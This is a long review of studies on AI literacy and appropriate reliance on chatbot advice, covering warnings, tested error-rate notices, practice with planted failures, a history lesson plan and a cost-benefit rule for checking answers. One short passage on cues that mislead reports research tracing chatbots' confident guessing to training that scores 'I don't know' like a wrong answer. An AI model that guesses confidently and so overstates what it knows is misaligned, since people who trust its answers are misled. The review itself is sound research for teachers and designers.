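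In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. After using it, 65 students were more accurate and 26 were less accurate. Both groups said the chatbot had influenced them more than the other 94 students did, so feeling influenced didn't indicate whether a student's accuracy had improved or worsened. Because every student heard the lecture, the study can't show its effect.

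Technical knowledge may not be enough either. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that people at each of five levels of expertise in maths, logic and machine learning relied on a machine learning system's recommendations when they shouldn't have. The scenarios were online descriptions with no real consequences, and the systems were much simpler than today's chatbots.

### Results in favour of explanation

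Explanations have sometimes done better. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) gave people tutorials before they made decisions with the help of a prediction model. People who were already good at the task relied on the model less where they could outperform it, but only if they had taken an interactive tutorial about the particular model they were going to use. The tutorials made no difference to people who were bad at the task, probably because they had no better answer than the model's. The benefit was therefore narrower than Haritz and colleagues suggest when they say that people became more discerning rather than more trusting.

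Puppart and Aru describe two other successes. In an earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin, people accepted wrong advice less often after a short text warned them that a model does worse on data unlike its training data. In a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The Estonian text was about the same length but had the opposite result. Part of the difference may be because earlier experiments mostly used simulated AI systems and university students, and part may be because the Estonian sample was small.

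Most surprisingly, just reminding people to check an AI's advice can help them judge when to follow it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) had 400 American crowdworkers answer two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They took the three-step test, with advice from GPT-4o. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. For a quarter of the participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. On the logic questions, these participants followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice alone. On the jars, the reminder didn't improve how appropriately they relied on the advice.

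Bo and colleagues measured the improvement by dividing the share of right advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. This ratio can rise even if discernment doesn't. Lesson X, the imaginary lesson that made learners more suspicious of all advice, would raise it from 1.8 to 2.8 while hardly changing d-prime. There is stronger evidence that the reminder improved discernment, because people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, which greater suspicion alone can't achieve.

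Still, the result comes from two logic questions, and final accuracy with the reminder was not reliably higher than without it. Bo and colleagues also expect the effect to fade as people get used to seeing the same sentence, so students may stop reading it after a month of homework.

### More suspicious or more discerning?

These results suggest that general warnings may change how readily people accept advice more than how well they tell right advice from wrong. This is probably because a warning about every answer makes right and wrong advice seem less believable by about the same amount.

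The Estonian experiment fits this hypothesis best because it measured decisions about both right and wrong advice. The health cards and the role-playing lesson give it weaker support because they measured attitudes. The physicians' trial and the medical students' exercise cannot test it because everyone in them had received the same teaching. The logic questions and Morrill and Noetel's study count against it.

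A general warning may improve discernment when it prompts people to do a check they are capable of, which would reconcile these results. Someone reminded to verify an answer to a logic question can reread the question and look for the flaw in the argument, but someone estimating the number of jellybeans in a jar can't count the ones hidden in the middle. The Estonian pupils could have checked the arithmetic, but their decision times give no sign that the text got them to try. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and testing it would require giving the same warning with questions that people can and can't check.

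To refute the hypothesis, a randomised experiment would need to use a warning that names no particular type of question. People who received it would have to accept wrong advice less often than people who didn't, and right advice at least as often, and their d-prime would have to be clearly higher. The difference would also have to last for some weeks and appear on tasks that people can't easily check.

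Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the Estonian one. With eight puzzles per pupil, it would need roughly 300 pupils for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.3 in d-prime. Repeating the reminder experiment with 50 logic questions instead of two would be a good start. If the benefit persisted, it would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

A school that has to choose a lesson now can't wait for this. Telling pupils to be careful will most likely make them reject more of a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. If the chatbot is usually right, that can easily do more harm than good.

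### Writing an explanation that people can use

Warnings are more likely to improve discernment if they vary from case to case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians who had taken AI training. The physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The ratings were averages from three other language models of different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9.

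The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the case ratings, but physicians could use only the ratings to decide which of the six recommendations to doubt. The trial also doesn't show that the physicians learned anything, since they may have been deferring to the lights and might do no better without them. Warnings about individual cases also have to match actual errors. A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to these, because it can be low for a choice between two synonyms and high for a false claim. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, another group saw the words in which GPT-4o had the least confidence highlighted in red and pink, and this affected reliance less than either of the other changes tested.

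A printed lesson can't rate individual answers, but it can list types of question and give an error rate for each. Learners have to be able to recognise each type before they know whether the answer is right. They can do this with "questions about our town" and "requests for a book or article on a topic", but not with "hallucinations", the usual word for made-up facts, because they can identify one only by checking.

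Error rates should be counts from a test that resembles what the learners will do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what a score of 85% on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic knowledge, would mean to an everyday user, and recommends simpler summaries of how a system is likely to perform. For the school with the history chatbot, a notice could read:

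> We tested the homework chatbot on 2 November 2026. It got 18 of 20 questions on general history right, but only 8 of 20 on the history of our town. Check anything it tells you about the town against the archive. We haven't tested it on other subjects.

This is about as short as a general warning, and it gives pupils a reason to treat two kinds of answer differently. It includes the chatbot's strengths, as Puppart and Aru recommend after seeing how much correct advice their pupils rejected. It also includes instructions on what to do. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages work better when they also explain how to respond to the danger.

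With 8 right answers out of 20, the chatbot's true accuracy on town history could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Pupils can still use these rough counts to decide which answers to check first, but a school would need several hundred questions to find out whether the chatbot had improved from 40% to 50%.

Zhou and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people can ask a chatbot anything, its answers vary, and nobody can reliably say how often a given prompt will lead to harm. They therefore recommend showing people where harm is likely to arise instead of giving them numbers. That is sensible for a company with millions of users who have different needs, but a school or clinic can count errors on its few most important tasks. For other tasks, telling users "we haven't tested this" is more informative than a warning that sounds equally serious about every subject.

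The date matters because learners compare what they read with what they see. Some people in the health experiment dismissed the examples on the cards. One wrote, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used", and another attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. Their objections had some basis, because the examples were taken or adapted from published lists of risks, not from tests of the product these people were using. The Estonian text's warning about simple maths was fair for GPT-4o in 2024, but a pupil who applied it to the best models of late 2026 would reject many right answers.

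A notice should therefore also name the version of the chatbot. When the supplier updates the chatbot, the school should take the notice down until someone there has repeated the test.

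## Teaching through practice with system failures

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on how people use automated aids in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that simple practice doesn't cure complacency either. They attributed both problems largely to attention, which drifts away from the automated task when people also have manual tasks to do.

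Short texts and warning cards have mostly had weak results, which fits the claim about instructions. But training can also mean letting people experience a system failure before one causes harm, and Manzey had already helped run an experiment on that.

### Two missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded for not following the instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically kept oxygen, pressure and temperature in range until something broke. An automated aid then gave an alarm, a diagnosis and repair steps. Students could check the system at any time by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and recent trends, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute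 and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so they could never give the aid their full attention.

All the students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. In a second session they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for about half the students, while for the rest it raised no alarm for two of the ten. The experimenters had students write down each fault they noticed and told them how they had done after every 20-minute block, so that nobody could overlook the misses.

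The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to two missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 74% across both groups, with almost no difference between them | |

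The groups were tiny. Judging from the percentages, about eight of ten warned students failed to notice the first missed alarm, compared with two of eleven exposed ones. Still, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. The exposed students had also checked the readings more often while everything seemed fine, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 for the warned students.

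By the second missed alarm, the warned students had nearly caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first one. The training helped because students learned it before the test instead of during it. That matters a great deal if the first failure could leave a crew without oxygen, and much less if a pupil loses one mark on a history essay.

Exposure to missed alarms had no visible effect on how students handled wrong diagnoses. On average, students in both groups looked at only 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. With 23 students, even a difference of 30 percentage points between the groups could have gone undetected. Bahner and colleagues also cite a 2006 experiment in which people encountered wrong diagnoses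 during training instead. They checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look at the readings any more often when the aid was silent.

Experiencing one kind of failure seems to protect people against that kind. Pupils who have caught a chatbot inventing a book may still miss a misleading summary of a real one. But they may also keep trusting its grammar corrections, which is an advantage over a general warning that could have led them to doubt those too. Lee and See used the term functional specificity for trust that varies across a system's functions in this way.

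People may not separate a chatbot's abilities as clearly as these students separated alarms from diagnoses. The aid's two functions were easy to tell apart, while a chatbot answers every kind of question in the same text box and the same tone. Muir and Moray (1996) also found that distrust can spread from one function of a machine to another.

### One early mistake

Two years later, in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a newer version of the simulation to study wrong diagnoses. They accepted only students who had passed a 45-minute test of finding faults without the aid, and they warned all 88 of them to check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then worked properly for either five or 20 faults before giving everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end.

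Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier mistake (20.4%) followed this last diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%). In the 2008 experiment, 74% of students followed the wrong diagnosis. The entry test may partly explain the lower rates here, since people who can find a fault themselves are better able to notice when a machine's diagnosis is wrong, but the two simulations also differed in other ways.

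The early mistake affected students' behaviour for longer than their attitudes. Their trust ratings fell sharply and recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they did not check less as their trust returned. Over two hours, students who had seen the early mistake looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and took no longer to decide. This was all within a single session, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last until the following week.

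In both experiments, just over three quarters fewer people were caught out when they had practised with the right kind of failure. Parasuraman and Manzey's claim is therefore too strong if it means no training helps. It holds up well for instructions, since every student in both experiments had heard the warning, and it also holds up if "prevented" means "eliminated".

Inattention explains the remaining errors better than lack of knowledge does. Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly say afterwards what the readings had shown. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that the students checked the readings without taking them in.

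### Practice with chatbots

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils heard how language models work and why they fail, then discussed flawed replies as a class. Next, they worked in small groups, starting with a goal and a ready-made prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and rewrote the prompt if necessary.

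Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this. The analysis covers 116 pupils, of whom 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
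| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The most impressive result is that trained pupils were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question when the chatbot gave them a thin answer. The evidence that they became better at telling good prompts from poor ones is weaker. Their d-prime was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it.

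Practice in rewriting prompts may have helped too. Pupils without the workshop scored about four points lower on problems where they had replaced a good prompt than on those where they had kept it. Trained pupils showed no such drop. Telling pupils to question a chatbot's output can do harm if they have nothing better to replace it with.

The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the test. If they were the less diligent ones, their absence inflated the results. The test took place two days after the workshop, so it could not show whether any effect lasted until the end of term. The poor prompts produced vague or incomplete replies more often than confident falsehoods, and the workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against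 outside sources.

Another exercise that seemed promising had disappointing results. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system that was right on eight reviews in ten. Participants judged two batches of ten reviews. Between the batches, three quarters of them "debugged" the system on eight other reviews by deciding whether its advice was wrong and correcting the coloured highlights that showed which words had influenced the advice. After each review, they learned whether the advice had been right and which highlights they should have changed. The control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

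After debugging, participants relied on the system less, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the system's was right, they switched to it 30% of the time, down from 38%. They also became no better at keeping their own right answers. But these changes did not differ reliably from those in the control group, so they are only weak evidence that debugging did harm. Tiredness or a harder second batch may explain them.

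Several features of the exercise may have made it less effective. Participants already thought the system was right on only about six reviews in ten, and then they saw eight practice reviews with wrong advice on half of them. They needed to see more of the system's successes. The feedback on highlights was also hard to use. For example, learning that "the" usually points slightly towards a fake review would not help a participant much in judging the next review.

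The larger difference from the simulator is probably that participants could not independently check who was right. Spacecraft operators who have seen a wrong diagnosis can look at the gas flow, but people who have seen a wrong verdict on a hotel review can only reread the review and feel less sure of the system. Practice with failures, like reminders to verify, may therefore improve discernment only when people can check what they doubt. This is a guess, because the experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of this one.

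### Role-play, inoculation and ICE-T

Learners can also find out how failures arise by acting as the model. In the tutorial from *Train Yourself as an LLM*, which takes about 15 minutes, they predict the next word of a text, imitate model answers and choose the reply that a human rater would prefer, while an on-screen score rises or falls. They see how a system trained this way can produce stereotypes, false statements or persuasive appeals.

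After the tutorial, each participant talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without giving any cause, and one steered people towards "featured" hotels. No real money changed hands. Across the three chatbots, people who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who had watched a video on the history of AI. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

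The tutorial changed behaviour, which most AI literacy lessons have not been shown to do. But it made people harder to persuade whether the request came from the charity or from the chatbot with no cause, and the paper acknowledges that the resistance was general. There were hints of selectivity among those who did pay, since people who had taken the tutorial promised more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. The experiment did not include factual advice, so nobody knows whether the tutorial would help a pupil reject a false date and accept a true one.

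Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes treating AI failures like a vaccine. He draws on William McGuire's 1961 finding that people resist persuasion better after practising a reply to a weakened version of the opposing argument than after having their existing beliefs reinforced. By analogy, a student who has been fooled by an invented citation should be more careful than one who has only heard that chatbots invent them. Komissarov expects learners to move from enthusiasm through disillusionment to deciding, for each answer, whether to accept it, verify it or take it to a human expert.

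His examples come from his own programming course of 57 students. One student let an AI system design an entire application, which failed during a live demonstration. He called the experience "humiliating", and afterwards he designed the structure himself and used AI for individual functions. An AI system warmly praised another student's data analysis, but a classmate immediately spotted a basic flaw in it. From then on, the student asked the system what was wrong with an approach before asking for its approval.

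Komissarov says the proposal is untested. He had no control group and no measure of calibration, and he knew which pattern he hoped to see. The analogy also fits calibrated trust imperfectly, because the body should fight off every virus, but a learner should accept most of what a good chatbot tells her. A treatment that only strengthens resistance would leave her with Mr Price's habits. Inoculation researchers also report "umbrella protection", in which resistance spreads to arguments that people have not practised against, but in the spacecraft experiments practice protected people only against the failure they had practised. Course designers should plan for this narrower protection until someone has tested whether it spreads more widely with chatbots.

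Haritz and colleagues acknowledge that their classroom framework, ICE-T, is also untested. Its name stands for intermodal transfer, computational thinking and explanatory thinking. In their example, pupils learn about classification by sorting animal cards on a table, drawing the sorting rules as a tree and then writing them as a program. At each step, they use a finished version, modify it and then make their own. They must also explain why the program behaves as it does, including how its training data led to its mistakes.

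Most classroom activities that reviewers have catalogued only have pupils use a finished model, so ICE-T would give them more to do. A pupil who adds a penguin to the cards sees the rule "has wings, therefore flies" fail, finds the cause and repairs it. This may not help her judge a chatbot better, because she can read every rule in her decision tree but cannot trace a chatbot's wrong answer through billions of numbers, and the chatbot's mistakes need not resemble her tree's.

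### When one mistake puts people off

Showing learners a failure can also cause what Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called "algorithm aversion". Many people in their experiments preferred a human forecaster to a statistical model they had seen make mistakes, even when the model had done better. A pupil who is right 70% of the time and stops using a chatbot that is right 90% of the time gets 20 more answers wrong in every hundred, though she may feel that she has learned to think critically.

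People also turn down good help without first seeing a system fail. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI systems did not use correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them. Wrong advice made them switch to a wrong answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. A lesson that treats over-reliance as the only danger would push teams like these to ignore more good advice.

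Haritz and colleagues report that Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Cheng and Chouldechova later separated control over an algorithm's output from control over how it works. Both reduced aversion to the algorithm, but control over how it works reduced it more. Haritz and colleagues build on this in ICE-T by having pupils modify a model before they make their own, although they note that a result about using a finished forecasting tool may not carry over to a classroom.

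Letting people adjust a model's forecasts solves only part of the problem, because it could make them just as comfortable with a bad model as with a good one. It suits a learner who has seen a good system fail and is about to stop using it, but she still needs to learn which answers to adjust.

The order in which learners see successes and failures may also matter. In the debugging experiment, people who saw the system's worst cases first later switched to its correct advice 29% of the time, down from 43%. Of those who saw its best cases first, 14 matched or beat the system's accuracy without simply copying it, compared with nine in each of the other debugging groups and 11 in the control group. None of the differences between the orders was statistically reliable. Even so, He and colleagues advise against starting with a system's weaknesses. The spacecraft students who were given a wrong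 diagnosis at the start of their session coped well, but they had already seen the aid work correctly in a practice trial and had readings to check it against.

### A lesson plan

Suppose the school with the history chatbot wants to spend two lessons on practice, and the chatbot gets 10% of its homework answers wrong. Nobody has tested the plan below as a whole, and some parts have better evidence behind them than others.

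Because protection seems to stay with the practised failure, the teacher should choose the failures that pupils are most likely to meet and miss. She can find the common ones by reading through a few hundred of the chatbot's real answers. Things left out deserve a place even if they look harmless. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people overlooked an omission in an AI system's reasoning, and still reported high trust or agreement, in 35% to 42% of cases. For contradictions and made-up content, the figures were between 9% and 14%. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends that students also meet answers that are plausible but wrong for the context, and answers that are correct for the wrong reason. It pairs them with independent ways to check, such as tests and documentation. For the history class, the list might look like this:

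| Failure | Example | How pupils can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Something important left out | An account of the town's great flood that doesn't mention the broken dam | Compare it with a newspaper report in the archive |
| An invented source | A history of the town that nobody wrote | Search the library catalogue |
| A true answer to a different question | Facts about another town with the same name | Compare the street names with a local map |
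| Agreement with the pupil's own mistake | The pupil gives the wrong year for the opening of the station, and the chatbot builds on it | Ask again without giving a year, then look it up |

Two examples of each failure are a reasonable start, since one wrong diagnosis or two missed alarms were enough to change what the engineering students did. The teacher has to plant these examples, for instance by mixing eight wrong answers with 16 right ones, because waiting for them to occur naturally would take too long. If the chatbot's errors were spread evenly over these four kinds, each kind would appear in 2.5% of answers, and a pupil would need to read about 120 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a given kind.

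Pupils need to know that a third of these answers are wrong, compared with a tenth in real use. They should then work through another 20 answers, of which only two are wrong, and estimate how often the chatbot is right before the teacher gives them the real figure. Otherwise the lesson could leave them with too low an opinion of the system, which is the main weakness of the debugging exercise.

How a teacher plants errors can also teach pupils something false. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool that secretly rewrote a chatbot's replies to make them wrong, but only while a pupil's instructions to it were vague. Pupils saw convincing errors, but they might conclude that a chatbot's answers are true if its instructions are good. It is safer to plant errors regardless of how well pupils write, to say at the start that some answers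 will be wrong, and to correct every error before the class ends.

The first four or five answers should be right, so that pupils see what the chatbot can do. After that, right and wrong answers should come in an unpredictable order. This sequence follows advice from the debugging experiment. The evidence for that advice is thin, but following it takes no extra effort.

Pupils should decide whether to accept, check or reject each answer before they get any feedback. Those who check should write down what they found, such as "chatbot 1847, archive 1874". Opening the archive is not enough, because pupils may look at the right entry without taking it in, as the students did with the readings. Pupils should also be able to correct part of an answer and keep the rest, which gives them some control and is closer to how they would use a chatbot's answer in an essay.

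Pupils should get feedback immediately, including the check that would have shown whether the answer was right. At the end, each pupil should count both the right answers she rejected and the wrong ones she accepted. A pupil who caught all eight planted errors but also marked six of the 16 right answers as wrong has mostly learned to reject answers.

There is little evidence on when to repeat the practice. The engineering students' second failure came in the same session as their first, and the French pupils took their test after two days. Komissarov cites a review of inoculation research that reported protection weakening after about 13 days without a booster, but that figure comes from work on persuasion and misinformation. A sensible guess is a 20-minute repeat after two weeks, then one each term, plus one using failures collected from the new version whenever the supplier changes the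 chatbot.

The repeats should use new examples and include one kind of failure that pupils have never practised. If they catch the familiar kinds and miss the new one, their protection is as narrow as the engineering students' was, and the next lesson should cover the new kind.

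## Deciding when to check, and keeping the skill to do it

In a practice lesson, pupils check a chatbot's answers because the teacher has set aside an hour for it. At home, with one evening for homework in four subjects, they can't follow the advice to "always verify", so they need a way to choose which answers to check.

### A rule for checking

A check is worth making if it saves more, on average, than it costs:

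error probability × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a system gets 2% of its answers wrong, and a five-minute check catches 80% of errors. If an uncaught error would waste ten hours of a user's work, checking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 600 minutes, or 9.6 minutes, so she should check. If it would waste one hour, checking saves about one minute on average, which is less than the check takes, so she shouldn't.

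For the same five-minute check, the error rate at which checking starts to pay depends on the stakes:

| Cost of an uncaught error | Check if the error rate is above |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42% |
| 1 hour | 10% |
| 10 hours | 1% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% |

Quick checks can save more time than thorough ones. If an answer has a 2% chance of containing an error that would waste ten hours, a one-minute check that catches half of such errors saves six minutes on average, for a net gain of five minutes. The five-minute check has a net gain of 4.6 minutes. An answer that passes the quick check has about a 1% chance of being wrong, so following it with the five-minute check is not quite worthwhile.

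Checks can also do harm, because people sometimes reject a right answer after checking it. If a user wrongly rejects 20% of right answers and needs half an hour to replace each one, these mistakes add almost six minutes to the average check. The five-minute check then takes more time than it saves, even on the ten-hour risk.

The rule works much better for people who know where a system fails. Ms Dunn's chatbot gets 10% of general history questions wrong and 60% of town history questions. Suppose a check in the archive takes three minutes and catches 90% of errors, and an uncaught error means 20 minutes of rewriting. A check saves an average of 1.8 minutes of rewriting on a general history answer and 10.8 on a town history answer, so a pupil who knows both error rates should check only the town history answers. A pupil who knows only that the chatbot is wrong 35% of the time would check all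 40 answers. The 20 general history checks would take her an hour and save 36 minutes.

Someone who follows the rule strictly will never check low-stakes answers, and so will never notice if they get worse. A few random checks solve this. If the error rate jumps from 2% to 20%, and a check catches 80% of the mistakes it looks at, ten spot checks have an 83% chance of finding at least one mistake, compared with 15% at the old rate.

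Some harms shouldn't be converted to hours for the formula, and nobody should use it to decide whether to see a doctor about a lump. The estimate of an error's harm should also include harm to other people and harm from every later use of the same answer. A wrong spreadsheet formula does much more harm than it first appears to if an office keeps copying the spreadsheet for a year.

### Answering before the AI does

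Medicine and aviation use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make people stop and think at set points. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them on 199 people who were using an AI system to help choose ingredients for healthier meals. Participants had to ask for the advice, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. As a group, these steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the most effective versions the lowest ratings.

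Answering first also shows people where to check. Take the earlier example of a person who is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI system that is right on 90%, with independent errors. When they agree, the AI is wrong 4.5% of the time, and when they disagree, it is wrong 21% of the time. If an error wastes an hour, the five-minute check saves about two minutes on average after an agreement and ten after a disagreement, so she should check only the disagreements. This depends on her committing to an answer before she sees the AI's, since agreement is weak evidence once she has read it. Answering first also takes time, and if working out an answer takes longer than looking it up, she should look it up.

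Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need such steps most.

The wording of the step seems to matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task feel harder, and adding the what-if questions brought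 no clear benefit. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, so a school that chose between such exercises based on pupils' preferences could easily pick the less effective one.

Making people stop doesn't ensure that they check anything. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a literature review tool that doesn't move to the next stage until a person makes a decision. After a short trial, 22 of 63 users said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. The survey doesn't show how many would actually have clicked through, or how many errors they would have missed, but it suggests that a required click can become a formality. A better step would ask for something that only a real check can supply, such as the number of the page that supports the claim.

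### Leaving the page

Hal Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT, tells students that if something "sounds fishy," they should consider that it may not be true. Wineburg and Ziv (2024), in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, object that students are at school because they don't yet know much, so they are poorly equipped to notice false claims. One of the two asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution. It replied that an unknown British soldier fired first and that two or three British soldiers died, neither of which would sound wrong to a 15-year-old. But nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier died there.

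Their alternative is to leave the page and consult other sources, a habit known as lateral reading. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew had watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it, and its professional look often fooled them. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to find out who was behind the site, and they reached better conclusions in less time.

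Schools can teach this. In a 2022 study by Wineburg and colleagues, 271 American high-school students who had six lessons on the fact-checkers' methods improved more at judging online sources than 228 similar students who had ordinary classes. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so some of the difference may have come from the teachers.

These results are about websites and apply only partly to chatbots. A reader who discovers that a lobby group runs a site learns something about every page on it. A chatbot's answer has no such owner to look up, and one paragraph can contain four true claims and a false one, so the reader has to check claim by claim. That takes longer, so it matters more which claims the reader chooses to check. Wineburg and Ziv suggest comparing the answer with Wikipedia, where claims are supposed to have sources that a reader can open.

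A small study by Li, Liu and colleagues, *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*, tested the habit directly with chatbots. In June 2025, it followed 19 high-school students through a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on made-up answers. All 19 already said they knew chatbots could be wrong. After the lesson they took far more precautions when answering questions about current events, but hardly any more when finding ten links to support one side of a debate. The study had no comparison group. The checking rule is one possible explanation for the difference, since opening and reading ten links takes longer than looking up a few facts, and a bad link in a practice debate does a student almost no harm.

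Two years after the Lexington example, Wineburg and Ziv still thought that teachers were overestimating their students. Their October article, *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?* (Ziv, 2026), lists four things that students don't understand about AI.

### Cues that mislead

To use the rule, people need to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, and they often judge this from the answer itself. Fluent writing is one of the worst cues, because a chatbot writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. It also seldom says it doesn't know. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) describes a paper by OpenAI researchers that traces this partly to scoring. In training, a model that answers "I don't know" gets the same score as one that answers wrongly, so guessing never lowers its score.

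Explanations can also mislead. They sometimes make people more willing to accept wrong advice, and may not describe how the system reached its answer. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the system being explained. They would rather have experts test a system's output than have users read accounts of its reasoning.

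An explanation can still help if it makes the answer easier to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A chatbot that gives the exact page of the parish register might cut a five-minute check to 30 seconds. Under the rule, the check would then be worth making even if an error would waste only an hour. Three paragraphs of plausible reasoning would give the pupil more to read without making the answer easier to check.

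Confidence labels look more useful, because they can differ from one answer to the next. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles and then see advice from a simulated AI system that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice carried a label of high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label fitted the advice, with high confidence when it was right or low confidence when it was wrong. On seven the label was reversed, and on five it was medium.

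AI advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence labels were correct, but by two when they were reversed. Most of the loss came from people ignoring good advice. When the AI was right but its label showed low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it. Wrong advice labeled as high confidence did less harm, although it led some people to abandon right answers.

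Outside an experiment, nobody tells users which confidence labels are accurate. In this experiment, the high and low labels were right on eight puzzles out of 15, barely better than a coin toss, and people still relied on them. A school can test its chatbot's labels by counting how often the answers under each label are right. If "high confidence" answers are right 19 times in 20 and "low confidence" answers 11 times in 20, pupils should save their checks for the low-confidence ones, but if the counts are 16 and 15, they should ignore the labels.

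### Knowing the subject

Some people are more likely than others to catch an AI's errors. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems with chatbot advice that was deliberately wrong on six of them. Students tended to make better decisions about the advice overall if they rated their programming knowledge more highly (a correlation of 0.37), enjoyed thinking about programming problems, or felt confident that they could program. Knowledge of AI was not significantly linked to over-reliance or under-reliance.

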